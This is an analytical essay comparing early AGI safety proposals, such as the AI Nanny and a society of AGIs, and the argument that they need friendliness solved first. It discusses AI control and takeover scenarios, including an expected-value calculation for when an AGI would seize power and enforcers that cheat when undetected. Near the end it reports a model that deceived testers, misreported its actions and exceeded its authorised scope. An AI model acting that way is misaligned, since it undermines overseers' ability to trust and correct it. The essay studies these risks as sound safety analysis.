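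The AI Nanny would act as a worldwide tripwire for dangerous research by others. Putting an AI in a box doesn't require its consent, at least if it has no moral standing, but many of those the AI Nanny controlled would be people, whose rights it might violate. Classifying its work as capability control doesn't settle whether it is permissible to control people this way.

Openness and transparency act on developers. Turchin and colleagues point out that when most teams share their results, an attempt to hide something stands out. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. Openness can work as a tripwire for developers, but someone else has to respond. It may also weaken capability control, because other people can run a published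 AGI without its makers' restrictions.

The society of AGIs is the clearest case of an incentive method, and Bostrom included living among similarly powerful agents as one way to provide incentives. Whether the incentive works depends on the balance of power. Suppose an AGI values continued cooperation at 10, a successful seizure of power at 100 and a failed attempt at −50. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), or 150*p* − 50, which exceeds 10 when *p* is greater than 0.4. With the same goals, the AGI would therefore keep the rules if its chance of success were 30 per cent but break them if it were 50 per cent.

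Humans would have trouble providing such incentives themselves. In 2010 Chalmers objected to Hanson's plan for law-abiding robots, arguing that the laws of much more powerful AIs might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite research finding that people who feel powerful tend to ignore social norms and feel less compassion for those who suffer. An AGI might not share this weakness, but the calculation above doesn't depend on it.

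Besides relying on incentives, Goertzel and Pitt wanted the AGIs to have similar ethics. Turchin and colleagues instead see an advantage in a network of AIs with different goals. If the makers of one AI leave something important out of its goals, another AI may still value it. This diversity offers some protection against bad motivation selection, but it also makes it more likely that some of the AIs will have goals that harm people.

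The global brain fits Bostrom's scheme only in Goertzel and Pitt's version. Their coherent blended volition resembles indirect normativity because nobody writes the values down in advance, though people rather than an AI would work out those values. Linking an AGI to the network is the reverse of boxing, so it gives up some capability control in the hope of better motives. Heylighen wasn't proposing a method of control, since he doubted that a stand-alone machine could become superintelligent.

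### Schemes that make room for society

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, written before Bostrom's book came out, divides the field into three classes. Societal proposals include regulation, bans and funding for safety research. External constraints restrict an AGI from outside, and internal constraints are part of its design. Openness and transparency, which have no place in Bostrom's scheme, fit in the societal class.

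Sotala and Yampolskiy place some proposals in unexpected categories. They discuss open source in a section on regulating research, although Goertzel and Pitt wanted it instead of regulation. They put Heylighen's global brain under "do nothing", among views that AGI poses little risk, but discuss coherent blended volition as a way for an AGI to learn values. They place the AI Nanny under internal constraints, regardless of its control over the rest of the world. They treat AGIs that police one another as an external constraint, but conclude that this is really a variant of various internal constraints, because most of the AGIs would need good values.

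Their survey also has a category between Bostrom's two classes, called motivational weaknesses. These are design features that make an AGI easier to control from outside without improving its values, such as goals it can satisfy with few resources. Sotala and Yampolskiy include Goertzel and Pitt's proposal that an AGI should consult people and other AGIs while it improves itself. They doubt that such restrictions would work on a very intelligent system. An AGI that didn't want to improve itself quickly might still build a copy that did.

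Turchin and colleagues sort proposals by how many AIs the world ends up with. Their four groups are:

- no AI, where people ban the technology or otherwise prevent it
- one AI, where the first superintelligent AI prevents the creation of others
- a net of AIs, where many AIs keep one another in check
- humans inside AI, where people enhance themselves or become part of the system

The AI Nanny belongs to the "one AI" group and mutual policing to the net of AIs group. Turchin and colleagues mostly discuss openness as a way to create such a net, and expect Brin's transparency to help the AIs watch one another.

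Turchin and colleagues also put SingularityNET and the global brain under "one AI", which seems odd for a network that Goertzel designed to have no central controller. They are thinking of an "AI-medium", a system that solves problems through the interactions of its parts but has no goals of its own. Markets and science already work this way. An AI-medium wouldn't have to take over the world, because it would appear everywhere at once. Bostrom's idea of motivation selection is hard to apply to it, because it has no goals to select. They warn that such a system might develop without regard for human values, and that one agent within it might eventually outgrow the rest.

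Their other main distinction is between local solutions, which make one AI safe, and global solutions, which protect people from every AI on Earth. Boxing an AI and giving it good values are both local solutions. Suppose 20 projects each have a 95 per cent chance of controlling their AGI, and their failures are independent. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. Even a very good local method may therefore leave the world in danger, unless the safe AGIs can stop the others. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly argue that any adequate plan must ensure that nearly all AGIs are either safe or unable to do much damage.

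### What the two-way split leaves out

Bostrom's two classes leave out much of what interested the builders: who develops AGI, how many AGIs there are and how quickly they appear. The term "capability control" also covers both limiting an AI's abilities and changing its surroundings. *Option control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the two. It contrasts control over an AI's motives with control over its options, which depend on both its capabilities and its environment. The idea of option control suits a society of AGIs better, because the other members make it harder for an AGI to seize power but don't reduce its intelligence.

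Even this broader scheme has no obvious place for Hibbard's worry that AI developers may betray the public. Bostrom discussed a related problem in the same chapter, before introducing his eight methods. A project's sponsor has to make sure that the developers serve the sponsor's interests, and then the project has to make sure that the AI serves the project's. He devised capability control and motivation selection for the second task, because many projects unrelated to AI already face the problem of untrustworthy staff.

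Bostrom designed his taxonomy to answer a narrower question, so the omission is not a fault. But openness and transparency would seem useless to anyone who treated the taxonomy as a complete list of ways to reduce the danger from AGI, even though both could expose a reckless company or a design with no safeguards.

Making AGI development open source and transparent doesn't settle what an AGI should want (motivation selection) or what it should be unable to do (capability control), which is why Goertzel and Pitt also proposed measures such as ethical teaching.

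Bostrom's methods describe the AI Nanny and the society of AGIs fairly well, but both proposals have problems that would remain under any of the other classification schemes. The AI Nanny's limit on its own intelligence depends on its motives, and the society's incentives disappear when one member becomes strong enough.

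## Whether the proposals need friendliness solved first

The AI Nanny and the society of AGIs both require AGIs that already behave fairly well. Sotala and Yampolskiy generalized this difficulty into an argument against relying on society to manage AGI. If they are right, several of the builders' proposals depend on friendliness, even though they were meant to work without it.

### The dependence argument

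Sotala and Yampolskiy aimed the argument at plans to fit AGIs into human society through laws, markets and good examples. It has five steps:

1. Some AGIs will never adopt good values, whatever environment they grow up in.
2. Society must therefore restrain those AGIs and stop them from gaining significant power.
3. Humans and narrow AI can't do this for long, because even a soft takeoff eventually makes AGIs very powerful.
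4. The enforcers must therefore be AGIs with reliable values.
5. Anyone who can build such AGIs could use the design directly, and the right design might bring a good outcome even in a hard takeoff.

They concluded that researchers should, for now, concentrate on designing safe AGIs. They said much the same about AGIs that police one another. This judgement about where to put effort doesn't make other measures worthless. They also supported regulation, because they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible scenarios.

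### Whether some AGIs will have bad values

Sotala and Yampolskiy support the first step with evidence about people. Psychopathic criminals are much more likely than others to reoffend, and some research suggests that therapy makes them more dangerous because it improves the social skills they use to manipulate people. Most cult members eventually leave. If human minds resist values that don't suit them, an AGI with a less humanlike mind might too, and it could hide its real goals throughout its education.

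Goertzel disputed the theory behind this step, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. In an April 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser, he replied that only likely combinations matter, and proposed an "interdependency thesis", on which intelligence and goals are closely linked in practice. This fits his doubt that a superintelligence would keep a goal as stupid as calculating the digits of pi. A reader of the dialogue pointed out that clever people already spend their lives inventing ways to calculate pi and building computers to do it. But those people also have families and other interests, so they are weak evidence about a mind that cares about nothing else.

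However, the step requires only that some AGIs turn out badly. To refute it, Goertzel's thesis would have to imply that bad goals are extremely rare, and he admitted that his intuitions were stronger than his arguments. The only claim he could fully defend about his own project, OpenCog, was that it "might turn out benevolent if raised properly".

### Whether people could restrain AGIs

The third step assumes a wide gap in power between AGIs and people. AGIs could open that gap without being much more intelligent than people, since they could copy themselves and coordinate better than humans do. People might also widen the gap by depending on AGIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of APACHE, a program that advises doctors. If hospitals come to follow its recommendations routinely, a doctor who disagrees has to challenge an authority. People could gradually stop overruling such a system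 even if they kept the formal right to do so.

People can still restrain AI systems, though sometimes slowly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot even though it was supposed to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That was soon enough in this case, but in 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-copying program with no intelligence, infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes.

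Controlling hardware is one way to slow the growth of the gap. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that progress in computer chips depends on a few expensive factories, which governments could easily regulate. Sotala and Yampolskiy were pessimistic about this because they knew of no case where the world had permanently given up such a widely useful technology. Anthony Berglas, who had proposed destroying powerful processors, later decided that nobody could restrict them effectively.

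Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledge another possible exception, that people might enhance themselves enough to keep up. The most promising method they found was mind uploading, or copying a person's brain into a computer program. An uploaded research team could run much faster than ordinary people and gain extra time to work on safety. But AGI may well come first. Yudkowsky compared building AGI to designing a Boeing 747, and enhancing people to enlarging a live bird until it could carry passengers. An uploaded team might also become enormously powerful, so everyone else would have to trust it instead of an AGI.

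Stuart Armstrong suggested a chain of overseers in which humans would check an AGI only slightly more capable than themselves, that AGI would check a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. He admitted that the chain could break at any point, because each member must correctly judge a cleverer mind and report honestly back down the chain. People would also have to trust the lowest AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy suspected that building the whole chain might be harder than building one safe AI.

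The third step is therefore plausible in the long run, but it leaves open how long people have. The builders meant many of their proposals for the transition after human-level AGI. If that transition lasts for decades, human oversight could give researchers time to make later systems safer. Goertzel now expects it to last only months, which makes the third step harder for him to reject.

### Whether the enforcers need good values

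AGIs might enforce the rules out of self-interest. J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher, argued that self-interest would be a useful trait in an AGI because a community can reward or punish a self-interested machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that the best strategy for a self-interested agent is "Machiavellian tit-for-tat", appearing cooperative when that is useful and cheating when it can get away with it. On that view, Hall's AGIs would enforce the rules only while cheating was risky.

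People could make cheating riskier by testing the enforcers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested mixing questions with known answers among unsolved ones. They also proposed leaving something tempting where an AGI was forbidden to go, and giving different AGIs the same problem to see whether their answers agreed. An AGI that couldn't distinguish a test from a real case would have a reason to behave well in both. These checks reduce how much people need to trust the enforcers' values, so the fourth step is too strong. The checks would fail against an AGI that could recognise the tests.

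### Whether a safe enforcer is safe for any job

The last step wrongly assumes that an AGI safe enough to enforce rules is safe enough for anything. An AGI that looks for unauthorised copies of other AGIs needs a definition of an unauthorised copy, not a complete account of a good future, just as a night guard can protect a hospital without knowing how to run it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that an AGI could be safe if it only calculated answers and pursued no goals of its own. The first team to build one might use it to gain enough power to prevent the creation of other AGIs.

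Yudkowsky accepted part of this distinction in a discussion with Karnofsky and two other critics, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He didn't care what produced a mathematical proof, as long as it wasn't a hostile superintelligence that could escape confinement. He was far more nervous about the parts of an AI that chose its actions or rewrote its code. By this standard, an enforcer that gives people evidence they can check needs less trust than one that acts on its own conclusions, as the AI Nanny would.

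It may be hard to keep the job limited, however. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an AI that only answers questions but might slant its answers to get more computing power, which it would use to answer more accurately. If its goal were to answer as many questions as possible, it might manipulate people into asking easy ones. Its owners would also be tempted to let it act on its own, as traders already do with programs that buy and sell too fast for a human to approve each decision. There would be the same pressure to let an enforcer act on its own, since a rogue AGI could act before a committee approved a response.

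The last step also overlooks careless rivals, who may not adopt a safe design even if another team has one. Unless the first safe AGI takes control of the world, its makers will still need laws, inspections or other AGIs to deal with everyone else's machines. So although the builders' arrangements need some trustworthy AGIs, those AGIs also need an arrangement of this kind.

### The four tasks in solving friendliness

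The dispute is easier to follow if "solving friendliness" means four separate tasks:

- **Specifying:** deciding which goals an AGI should have, or how it should learn them
- **Instilling:** making the AGI adopt those goals
- **Keeping:** preserving the goals as the AGI learns and changes itself
- **Verifying:** finding out whether the work on the other tasks has succeeded

Yudkowsky distinguished philosophical failure, in which people build the wrong thing and wouldn't benefit even if it worked perfectly, from technical failure, in which the AI doesn't work as its makers think it does. Specifying bad goals is a philosophical failure, while an AGI that never adopts its goals or later loses them is a technical one. The distinction matters for verification because a proof that an AGI will always follow its goals doesn't show that the goals are good.

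Keeping goals becomes harder the more often an AGI modifies itself. Yudkowsky regarded each modification as a potentially critical failure. If every change had a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the goals, an AGI would have about a 37 per cent chance of making 1,000 changes with its goals intact. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, deals with this by rewriting itself only after proving that the new version will serve its goals better. Goertzel and Pitt's objection about describing the surroundings would apply to those proofs.

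Verification is harder because of what Yudkowsky called context change. After 1,000 draws from a barrel without a failure, he would trust the next draw from that barrel. But moving an AI into the real world after it has behaved well in 10,000 simulations is like switching to a different barrel, and becoming superintelligent would change its situation even more.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the discussion, agreed that a superintelligence would need much more work than existing systems, but doubted that its makers had to design it for safety from the beginning. He thought the more safety research people did, the later they could add the results to a system. Amodei, another participant, doubted that containing parts whose inner workings nobody fully understood, such as a vision system, would necessarily make an AI dangerous. If they are right, builders have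 more freedom to begin with an imperfect AGI and improve it.

The early proposals need different amounts of each task:

| Proposal | Specifying | Instilling | Keeping | Verifying | Systems that must behave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | A long list of goals, precise enough to rule by | Very reliably, since nobody could overrule it | For up to 200 years, with little self-modification | Almost entirely before launch | One, and later its successor |
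| Open source | Left to each developer | Left to each developer | Left to each developer | Outsiders help, but can't see private versions | Nearly every powerful version |
| Transparency and sousveillance | Enough agreement to recognise a dangerous project | Left to each developer | Left to each developer | Well enough to persuade people to act in time | Nearly every powerful AGI, unless people stop it |
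| Society of AGIs | Shared rules and similar ethics | In a dependable majority | In a majority, while no member pulls far ahead | Continuously, by other members | Most members at any one time |
| Global brain, in Goertzel and Pitt's version | A blend that people accept | Well enough that the AGI wants more than approval | After it outgrows its human teachers | No special method | Each AGI that learns this way and becomes powerful |

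### Where the proposals lower the bar and where they raise it

In a society of AGIs that can restrain one another, each member can be less reliably safe. Suppose the world has 1,000 AGIs and any dangerous one could cause a catastrophe. For a 99 per cent chance that all of them are safe, each can have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. Now suppose the good AGIs can restrain as many as 100 bad ones. Each could then have a 1 in 20 chance of being dangerous, because about 50 would go wrong and the number would be extremely unlikely to exceed 100. This lower standard is enough only if the failures are independent, because a flaw shared by most members would produce more dangerous AGIs than the others could restrain.

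Open source can raise the required standard of safety in the same way. Everyone who modifies a published AGI has to make their own version safe, whereas a closed project has only one system to get right. If nothing restrains the modified versions, each may have to meet something like the standard of 1 in 100,000. Outside criticism makes a typical version safer, but it would have to make the worst ones safer too. Keeping code closed doesn't avoid this problem if many companies build their own AGIs.

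An AI Nanny's goals would be easier to keep stable because it hardly modifies itself, and only one system would have to behave well. The proposal helps much less with specifying the right goals, and Muehlhauser and Salamon thought its makers would still face most of the problems of Friendly AI. It also postpones part of the work, since someone must make the Nanny's successor friendly before the handover. Goertzel and Pitt imagined one team building an AI Nanny while another hurried to build a rapidly self-improving AGI, each with its own copy of the same OpenCog code. Work that makes the Nanny easier to build could therefore also help the project it is supposed to stop.

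The global brain proposal would have the public, rather than programmers, specify an AGI's goals. This may well produce better goals, but even if everyone agreed on them, engineers would still have to make an AGI adopt and keep them. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that an AGI that took control in a hard takeoff would do so before people had finished teaching it. They also thought a blend of people's values that needed everyone's consent was unworkable in a large group, because anyone who stood to lose could block it.

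Transparency moves much of the verification to outsiders. The dependence argument applies least to this proposal and to open source, because both influence human developers and can do some good before any AGI is too powerful to restrain. Both proposals help people carry out the four tasks but can't replace those tasks. If outsiders discover that nobody knows how to make an AGI keep its goals, the most useful thing they can do is stop the project until somebody does.

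### Flawed people and working institutions

The builders' best reply is to point to human institutions. Nobody has proved that judges are honest or that bank clerks will never steal. But courts allow appeals, and banks divide duties between employees and bring in outside auditors, so one dishonest person can do only limited damage. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that society has no reliable way to instil chosen values in people, and that its limited success often rests on incentives and threats of punishment. They meant this as a warning about AGI, but the builders could take it as encouragement, because civilisation works tolerably well even though nobody has solved the four tasks for human beings.

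The economist James Miller explained Hanson's hope that AGIs would let humanity keep its wealth by comparing humanity to retired people. Younger workers could join forces to take retirees' savings, but they don't, an example of how institutions sometimes protect people who have little to offer in return. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because young people expect to grow old and usually care about someone who already has, while an AGI might have neither reason to be kind.

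The pessimists answer that the members of human institutions have similar power. A corrupt judge can't defeat the police, and a dishonest clerk can't outwit everyone at the bank indefinitely. Tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation for cooperation and harm for harm, works when both sides have comparable options, but a weak player can't effectively punish a much stronger one.

Goertzel and Pitt gave some of the best evidence for this answer. They warned that people with far more power than those around them, and no oversight, often abuse it. They also imagined a human who could outwit everyone else and might therefore abandon ethics to pursue personal wants. They were explaining why an AGI shouldn't have a human motivational system, but their example also shows why an institution that can manage ordinary people might not manage an AGI, unless the AGI's goals are much more reliable than ordinary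 people's.

A powerful group can also ruin a weaker one without breaking any law. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always some wage at which a horse was worth employing, but once engines spread, that wage no longer covered the cost of its feed. Unlike horses, humans could own property, but AGIs that understood them well enough might trick them into one bad trade after another or sell them addictive products. A court that only enforced contracts would have no reason to intervene.

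The institutional reply is therefore strong while no AGI or group of AGIs can defy everyone else. During that time, institutions can tolerate a good deal of bad behaviour, which Friendly AI can't. To rely on institutions for longer, people would have to keep power balanced as AGIs improve, and none of the builders showed how to do that.

### What recent evidence implies for AI overseers

An AI overseer needn't have perfect values, but it must report accurately and stay within its authority. OpenAI found weaknesses in both areas when it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had intended to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, didn't accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking for further instructions.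 OpenAI announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and telling users about its work.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* says the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", where an AI stops before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. An overseer would face the same trade-off. If it gives up easily, a determined rogue will get past it, but if it is too persistent, it may exceed its own authority. In a society of AGIs, a newer and more capable member would also not necessarily police the others better than the one it replaced.

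The decision supports the builders in one respect. OpenAI's staff noticed the problems, judged them serious and kept the model from the public, so people could still do some verification without a perfectly trustworthy AGI. But their tests could reveal only the deception the model failed to hide. Jain also said that OpenAI's bar was particularly high for models it releases to users. A company might never have to decide whether to release a model that oversees other AIs internally, although that model's mistakes could matter more.

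Evidence from Anthropic is more encouraging. In an August 2026 study, AI systems working as researchers mitigated ten alignment failures, in which an AI departs from what its developers intend. This suggests that people may be able to solve part of friendliness and use AI to help with the rest. Omohundro had similarly proposed using tightly constrained AIs to help design more capable ones that were still safe. An imperfect AI is easier to use for this work than for policing, because people can test a proposed repair and reject it if it fails.

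The result is weaker support for putting such systems in charge of others. Mitigating a failure doesn't eliminate it, and somebody has to recognise a failure before anyone can repair it. If the AI researchers shared a hidden flaw with the system they were repairing, whatever caused the flaw might also keep them from noticing it. An overseer of powerful AGIs in the outside world would also have less room for error than a researcher. People can discard a researcher's bad repair and try again, but they might not get another chance after an overseer lets a rogue AGI escape.
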